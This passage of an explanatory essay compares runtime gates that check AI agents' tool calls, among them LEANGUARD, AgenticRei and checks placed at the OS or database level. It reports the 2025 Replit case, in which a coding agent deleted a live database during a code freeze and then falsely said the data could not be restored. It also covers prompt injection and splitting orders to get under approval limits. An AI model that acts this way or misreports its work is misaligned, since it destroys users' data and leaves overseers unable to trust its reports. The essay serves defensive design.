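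Most refusals don't have such a simple fix. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to argument values, and the search repaired 88 of those, typically in 2 milliseconds. In other cases the agent needed another tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval. In 344 cases there was nothing to fix, because the action was already done or the policy didn't allow it at all.

The governor's search for a release position differs from this repair in several ways.

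| | Governor | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The target | The tool, and whatever the designers decide an edit must preserve |
| What can change | The weapon and the release position | Arguments, such as an amount or a payment method |
| Which candidate wins | The least harmful position for the first acceptable weapon | The first candidate with a proof |
| If none is acceptable | No attack | The refusal stands |
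| When the search ran | Before the simulated attack | After the recorded conversations had ended |

LEANGUARD searches for a version of the call that the rules allow. This version may not be the least harmful one unless the designers order the candidates from least to most harmful.

### Whether the customer still wants it

The governor could change the weapon without asking anyone because the order was only to engage the convoy. But a customer may care about the details that a repair changes. Eighteen of LEANGUARD's repairs charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. That satisfies the airline's policy, but a customer who wanted to use up the certificate has to pay.

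In another case, an agent requested payment of a telephone bill that wasn't yet overdue. The search proved that the policy would allow a request for the customer's overdue bill instead. That may have been the right bill, since another agent made the same switch in a different task and succeeded. But a customer who wanted to settle the first bill early would have received a request to pay the second.

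The designers have to write a condition for when an edit preserves the user's intent. Lean can prove that an edit meets this condition, but not that the condition captures what the user wanted.

Sankar and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the repairs were sensible. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and it completed 16 of those tasks, compared with only 7 of the other 66. But agents that find the right correction may also be better at the rest of the task, and no agent received a repair from the search.

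Repair can also make an unwanted action look acceptable. If planted text tricks an agent into returning a kettle that the customer wants to keep, correcting the call so that the refund goes to the right card still lets the return go through.

The customer's confirmation protects against this better than the proof does. In LEANGUARD, a confirmation covers only the exact arguments the customer approved, and a repaired call must pass the ordinary check again, so changing the card should require a new confirmation. The repair is then a suggestion to the customer, and its value depends on whether she reads it.

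### Duties after a permitted action

AgenticRei deals with what must happen after the gate allows a tool call. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) built it on Rei, a policy language that three of them published in 2003. Rei has permissions, prohibitions, obligations that come with a permitted action, and dispensations that waive an obligation.

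Their main example is an agent that makes payments for a financial company. One rule prohibits it from making high-value payments on its own. A second rule permits a payment if the agent presents treasury approval. That permission carries an obligation to file a report within 15 days with FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports on large transactions. A dispensation waives the report if the other party is legally exempt.

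"Obligation" has a different meaning here than in Arkin's governor, where an obligation had to be satisfied before an attack. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word in a third sense, for an approval that must come before a risky action, which is closer to a LEANGUARD requirement.

When AgenticRei permits the payment, it always records the obligation to file a report and notifies the agent. It can't make the agent file the report, so it tracks the deadline and raises an alert if the report is late, but by then the payment has gone through.

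One way to get a duty carried out more reliably is to have software do it. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does this for assistants in cars, by estimating the state of the car after the agent's proposed actions and adding any further actions needed to satisfy the rules. Another way is to block a later action until the agent has done its duty. In TraceGrant, the contract system from Liao and colleagues, an obligation becomes active only when the ones it depends on are complete. AgenticRei could similarly block further large payments while a report is overdue.

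### When rules conflict

The policy permits the treasury-approved payment but also prohibits high-value payments, so it needs a way to choose between the two rules. AgenticRei gives the permission priority over that prohibition in a separate statement. A second statement gives the dispensation priority over the duty to report. If no permission applies, the gate refuses the call.

This is more flexible than the governor's fixed order because an exception can apply to one rule without weakening the others. The log also records which rule decided the case. But anyone who can add a priority statement can override a prohibition. Joshi and colleagues want a higher authority to control such changes, and say that a formal procedure for doing so is an open problem.

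Their evaluation consists of worked examples and a speed test, in which each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. They report no trial with agents doing tasks or under attack, and the prototype only simulates checking whether an approval is genuine.

The payment policy suggests why such trials would be useful. According to the text, the agent must report permitted payments above the legal threshold, but the printed rule requires a report for every payment with treasury approval. The rule also checks who issued the approval but not which payment it was for. Taken literally, it could let approval of one payment authorise another, which LEANGUARD's confirmations are designed to prevent.

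### Limits on amounts and the hard problem

Both systems can encode a limit on how much an agent does. In LEANGUARD's DTap policies, a permission can specify a maximum amount, a destination and a period of time. A repair can also reduce an amount to fit the limit. In the paper's example, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, and the search reduces a proposed payment of 70 to 40. This is the easy part of proportionality in Sharkey's sense. It is easier for payments than for bombs because software can read an amount exactly but can only estimate a blast.

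A smaller action isn't always more proportionate, though. If a supplier delivers nothing until it has been paid all 70 units, paying 40 wastes the money. Arkin's search avoided the equivalent mistake by covering only release positions that would neutralise the target. LEANGUARD allows a reduction only if the task accepts a smaller amount, so somebody has to know whether it does.

Amounts are also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. Deleting three customer records may matter more than deleting three million lines of an old log. A limit on the number of deletions would treat deleting the log as more harmful unless the rule also distinguished between types of data, and someone would then have to decide how much each type matters.

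AgenticRei's rule on high-value payments depends on a similar decision. The printed policy gives no figure for "high value", and other software attaches that label to the payment before the gate applies its rules. Joshi and colleagues want raising the threshold to count as a policy change that somebody must authorise, but this works only if the figure is in the policy files rather than in the other software's settings.

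The hard problem is deciding whether to act at all. Sharkey asked whether a strike might set back the military's own aims by angering the local population. A shop faces a much milder version when a loyal customer asks for a refund just after the return period ends. A cap can limit the shop's loss, but it can't determine whether the customer's goodwill is worth that loss. AgenticRei can send the decision to someone with the authority to make it, as it does with the treasury. That person still needs to know about the particular customer and refund, and an approval that names only its issuer doesn't show that the issuer knew these details.

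## The Replit deletion and actions that no gate checks

Every gate described so far, including LEANGUARD, can check only the calls that reach it. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after the user had told it to change nothing. No separate software enforced that instruction.

### What the user reported and what Replit confirmed

The user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for the business-software industry. He was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. Based on his social media posts, Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". SaaStr adds that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

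The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune reported that he recovered it manually, but in a post that LatestLY reproduced, he credited Replit's rollback function. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A model produced that explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which holds live data, and said this should never have been possible. According to NDTV, he also promised a refund and an investigation into what had happened. He acknowledged the complaints about the freeze, but Fortune quotes nothing from him on the number of warnings or on SaaStr's allegation that the agent tried to conceal the deletion.

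Replit also confirmed, in a blog post excerpted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. This made the deletion possible, and SaaStr says its team had never imagined such a setup.

### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced that Replit was separating the two databases. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying this would "prevent this categorically". According to SaaStr, the agent now works only on the development database by default. Replit also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the company's own documentation, and developed a mode that lets users plan with the agent without changing their code.

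The separation is an example of least privilege. A gate that forbids deletions has to recognise a deletion, but an agent without write access to the live data can't delete it with any command. Some risk remains when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit warns in its documentation that database changes made at that point can cause data loss, but publishing is a single recognisable step, so a person or a gate can check it.

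Another page of Replit's documentation suggests asking the agent to run a "read-only query" on the production database. If only the wording stops the agent from changing data, the request has the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze. A database connection that rejects changes would avoid this weakness.

SaaStr doubted that the planning mode solved the freeze problem. The mode lets a user talk with the agent without changing anything, but the user has to leave it to get any work done. SaaStr thought a true freeze had been impossible to enforce on Replit's platform and that enforcing one remained a problem on all platforms of this kind.

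### Why the freeze was not a gate

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that neither a prompt nor a developer's standing instructions can serve as an enforcement point. A model may follow an instruction nearly every time, but when it fails to, nothing independent of the model intercepts the action, and nothing records a decision to allow or refuse it. The authors still value training models to follow instructions more often, because it leaves fewer bad calls for the gate to catch.

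Arkin put his rules in the governor, a separate program that could block an attack however aggressive the control software was. Lemkin, by contrast, gave his code freeze instruction to the agent it was supposed to restrain.

A simple rule in a gate would enforce the freeze by refusing every call that changes anything until the user lifts the rule. This requires no judgement about the agent's reasons. The difficulty is making sure that every change passes through the gate.

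### One weapon release, many routes to a database

Arkin's group called the governor a "deliberate bottleneck". It had to check only one kind of dangerous action, firing a weapon, and every command to fire went through the lethality permitter.

A coding agent may be able to delete a database with a database tool, a shell command, a script it has written, or a button on a web page. A gate on the database tool covers only the first. The intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is one reason to take such gaps seriously.

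One answer is to give the agent fewer routes, for instance by removing the shell. This restores something like Arkin's bottleneck, but it makes a coding agent much less useful. The other answer is to put the check at a later point that several routes pass through.

### Where a check can sit

Zhou and Zhang point out in their survey of access control that a check's position determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. The table combines their examples with the positions that Surapani and colleagues compare.

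| Position | What the check can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, the program that runs the model | The user's task, earlier steps, the tool and its arguments | Actions that don't go through the framework; what a script does once it is running |
| Tool server | The operation, the object and the credentials presented | The user's task; whether planted text prompted the call |
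| Network, for instance a filter on browser requests | Requests to outside services | Changes on the local machine; the purpose of a request, unless someone has matched requests to actions |
| Operating system | Access to files, processes and network connections | Whether an email or a payment fits the task |
| The service itself, such as the database | Every request that reaches the data, by whatever route | The person and the task behind the credentials |

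Moving a check from the model toward the resource makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information about the task. A database that rejects all changes during a freeze would stop a deletion by any of the four routes above, because they all end at the database. But if the user has asked the agent to delete one old table, the credentials the database receives don't identify which table the user meant.

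Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend controls at several positions. The framework filters out irrelevant tools, the tool server applies rules about resources, the operating system limits damage to the machine, and the service confirms the final operation.

This works only if each position passes the user's limits on to the next. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the framework records this correctly. It then gives the agent a credential that reads only "may send mail". The mail server finds the credential valid and would deliver any document to anyone. Both components follow their own rules, but the credential leaves out the user's limits on content and recipient.

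Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives all the effects that those controls allow, α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. In the example, a delivery to Bob is in the set on the left but not in the set on the right.

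Software can check this condition in restricted cases, but only if someone has correctly described what each tool can do. If a tool starts forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same, the software will still use the old description and pass an unsafe system.

### The argument for the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) similarly argued in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that every robot should have an "ethical substrate", a layer between all its higher-level software and its sensors and actuators. This layer would have to approve each planned action and every new or updated module.

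One reason was that owners and thieves can remove anything installed higher up. They imagined terrorists stealing a military robot and discarding its ethical software, and compared this to car speed limiters, many of which owners can easily disable without making the car harder to drive. This objection applies to Arkin's governor, which his group described as largely a "bolt-on" component, because a robot without it could still fly and fire.

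Their other reason was that modules can be acceptable separately but not together. In their example, a hospital robot has one module that obliges it to take care of a poor patient's needs. Another module records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot's general knowledge supplies the rest:

care for needs ∧ patient needs money ⇒ give money ⇒ have money ⇒ sell drugs ∨ legal work

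Legal work is unavailable, so the duty of care leads to selling drugs, which the robot's rules forbid. Each module passes a check on its own, but when Govindarajulu and Bringsjord combined all the statements, a theorem prover found the contradiction.

The example is a good reason to check everything together, but the operating system doesn't have to do the checking, since a framework with access to both modules could run the same proof. The reasons to use the operating system are that its checks cover more and are harder to remove. Those reasons also apply to an agent's shell, where one command can start many programs.

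They apply less well to actions on other people's computers. An operating system can stop a program from deleting local files, but Surapani and colleagues note that it can't determine whether the user's task authorises an email. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's substrate would have had more information, because each module was to come with a list of what it treated as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a description of its knowledge and abilities. They allowed for modules built from neural networks, but a language model has no complete list of the things it might do.

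A layer that reasons about so much is also hard to verify. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted a formal proof that it worked, but conceded that few people had the training to produce one. Their own system did not meet their requirement either. They had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots, so the robot called their ethical software only when it classified a situation as ethically charged. An action the robot wrongly classified as routine would have gone unchecked.

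### Harm from a sequence of permitted calls

Even a check that covers every action can miss harm that builds up over several of them. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A user may have good reasons to allow each action, but together they can leak the file. Similarly, a purchasing agent with a 5,000-euro approval limit could spend 9,800 euros without approval by placing two orders of 4,900 euros.

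Arkin's governor had the same weakness. The table of permitted collateral damage set a limit for each attack, but the published algorithm kept no total, so several attacks with "low" damage could add up to more than the table would have allowed in a single attack. The ethical adaptor would not have corrected this, because it reacted only when the damage was greater than predicted.

Batzorig and colleagues criticise ethical governors for judging individual actions or short plans, and propose judging the whole course of a machine's behaviour. Their measure of deviation at each step is

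Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

where φᵢ is negative if the action breaks norm i, and αᵢ is the norm's weight. The design keeps track of the accumulated deviation, which they call "mechanical guilt". But if every action satisfies every norm, Ψ is zero each time, and so is the total. The measure can catch many small violations, but it catches a harmful series of permitted actions only if some norm already refers to what happened earlier. For groups of machines they add terms for pairs and for the whole group, which somebody would likewise have to define.

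The simplest way to refer to the past is to store one fact about it. Let cₜ be true if call t reads a confidential file, and let sₜ be true if any earlier call has done so. After each call, the gate updates its record by

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ∨ cₜ

and it blocks call t if the call sends something outside the company while sₜ is true. This takes almost no memory or time. Other systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey keep more. SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of the agent's interactions, VIGIL checks the order of calls and how values pass between them, and Bounded Agents keeps a session history with budgets.

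All of these can connect only the calls they observe. If the agent reads the file through a monitored tool and sends it through an unmonitored one, the history lacks the second call. Somebody also has to anticipate the dangerous combination, which is especially hard when the harm comes from what the agent infers rather than what it does. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may work out a relationship that none of those sources discloses. Surapani and colleagues list possible remedies, such as limits on queries and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but consider none of them settled.

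### What it costs to keep a history

The one-fact gate takes little compute but blocks too much. Once an agent has read a salary file, it can't email a restaurant to book a table. CaMeL, another system in the survey, is more precise because it tracks the sources of each value, so the restrictions on the salaries need not apply to a restaurant's address. This requires separating planning from data processing, since a model that has read everything could repeat any of it in any message. Developers then have to build the agent around the gate instead of adding the gate to an existing agent.

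Histories also have to be shared when several agents work on one task. Suppose a user allows the purchase of one item and two agents are looking for it. If each is allowed to buy one, together they may buy two. If u items have been bought, r are reserved for purchases in progress, and the limit is L, the gate should allow a purchase of q items only if

u + r + q ≤ L

and it must reserve them in the same indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could pass the check before either purchase is on record. The price is that agents must sometimes wait for each other, and that one unreliable store can hold up the rest.

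If a store doesn't respond, for example, the gate can't determine whether the purchase went through. Releasing the reservation risks buying a second item, while keeping it may block the task indefinitely. Ordinary software handles this by repeating the request with the same identifier, so the store can detect duplicates. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may instead try another store or split the order, and then the identifiers no longer match.

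There is little evidence on how much delay all this adds. Surapani and colleagues rate the delay at each position as low or moderate, but these ratings are not timings. Zhou and Zhang want future benchmarks to measure the delay, along with the extra text that models must process and the number of times users must step in.

That last drawback matters because permissions can also become outdated. An approval that made sense at the first step may no longer apply at the fiftieth, after the agent has finished the original task or the user has changed the instructions. A gate that keeps a history can detect this and prompt the user again. Surapani and colleagues expect that users who are prompted too often will grant broad, lasting approvals, like the "Allow Always" that let Muse give out Robb's address.
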